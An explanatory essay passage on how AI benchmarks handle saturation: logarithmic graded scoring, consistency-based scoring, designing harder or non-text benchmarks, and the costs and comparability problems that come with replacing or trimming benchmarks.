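A result that is invalid or no better than the baseline scores 0, and the maximum score for any task is 3. Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast. An agent that doubles the program's original speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling in this example adds half a point. Without the logarithm, a speed-up of 64 times would score 21 times as much as the expert's result, and a few tasks could make up most of the total. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the score without the logarithm, but only 11% with it.

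Finer grading is useful when a task has a natural quantity to measure and many attempts are well above the pass mark. It didn't help on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, where pass/fail grading separated the top ten into four groups and the graded score separated them into only three. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of attempts beat the reference, so finer grading could add little information.

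Many tasks have no quantity, such as running time, to measure. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tests measure such a quantity, compare it with a threshold, and then discard the number. Dong and colleagues found no such tests in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

One study reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and recorded numerical results, for about $115. Pass/fail grading couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT‑6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task, all three models passed every attempt, but Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9 times and the others' was 1.3 times. Over all the tasks, the finer score didn't clearly establish which model was best. It separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail grading had, and that result was borderline.

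A customer may also have no use for those differences. If a customer only needs a program to finish within a minute, finishing in a second is no improvement. The evaluator should change the grading only if the extra quality matters for the original claim.

Questions with one right answer need a different approach, such as stricter scoring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability with 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they have to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and similar prompts. The stricter rule widens the spread from 2 points to about 12 without any harder questions, but it measures how dependable a model is rather than how difficult a question it can answer.

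A benchmark needs harder tasks when models reliably find the right answer and there is nothing further to grade. Dong and colleagues showed that raising the pass mark on the same tasks is a poor substitute for finer grading. They did not test new versions with different tasks, so their results are no reason to avoid such versions.

### Replacing a benchmark

Epoch AI argues that the old way of designing reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. Those benchmarks used only text, had easily graded answers, and set tasks that experts could complete within several hours and do better than AI. Epoch AI advises benchmark creators to give up at least one of those features.

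Building a benchmark that isn't limited to text can take fairly little work. Epoch AI's staff labelled the pieces of an IKEA furniture kit and asked models to find where each piece first appeared in the instructions. The best models got about 40% right. A benchmark that isn't limited to short tasks could ask a model to write a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, or to play a long series of card games and learn from them.

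Giving up *easy grading* lets a benchmark test work such as research articles, but people have to judge the results. Epoch AI suggests using judgements that professions already make, as when official judges graded AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Giving up *human superiority* means setting tasks that experts haven't solved or perfected. A program can check proposed solutions to some unsolved mathematics problems. Optimisation tasks, such as those in ALE-Bench, also suit the graded score because a model's score can keep rising after it passes the best human's.

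Each of these changes takes more time and money than the old format. HLE's organisers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract questions. A grader can also take more work to build than the task itself. Dong and colleagues cite OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark whose creators spent twice as much effort on each task's grader as on the task. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than evaluators have for creating meaningful new tests.

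Adamczewski replies that good measurements also become more valuable, because knowing what powerful models can do becomes more important. That is a good reason for the field to pay for new benchmarks, but not for every user to switch to them. A company that only wants to know whether its model can still do basic arithmetic can keep using GSM8K.

Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on flagship models from seven developers and found that only a third of the results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those for the same developer's previous flagship. OpenAI abandoned one coding benchmark and then its recommended successor within five months. Artificial Analysis delayed some updates to its index to keep it stable during major model launches.

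When version 5 was released, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. Because the tests had also changed, the wider gap doesn't by itself show that open models had suddenly fallen much further behind.

Removing easy tasks from a benchmark costs less than writing harder ones, but it can make gaps between models look larger. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2 because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT‑6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both still answered all 30 dropped questions correctly, they would score 84% and about 78% on the full set. The shorter test saves money and keeps these two models in the same order, but the gap between them is 11 points instead of about 6.

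The largest financial risk in building a new benchmark is that models will master it before it is finished. Burnham recommends first testing current models by hand on a few sample tasks near the hard end of what the benchmark will cover, and publishing a small version early. If the models complete those tasks, the evaluator can choose a different project after a few days' work, having learned much of what a saturated benchmark would have shown. If the models still fail after half a day of serious effort to make them succeed, the full benchmark is more likely to be worth building. GPQA needed many experts to write and check its questions, but by Burnham's estimate it remained useful for about two years.
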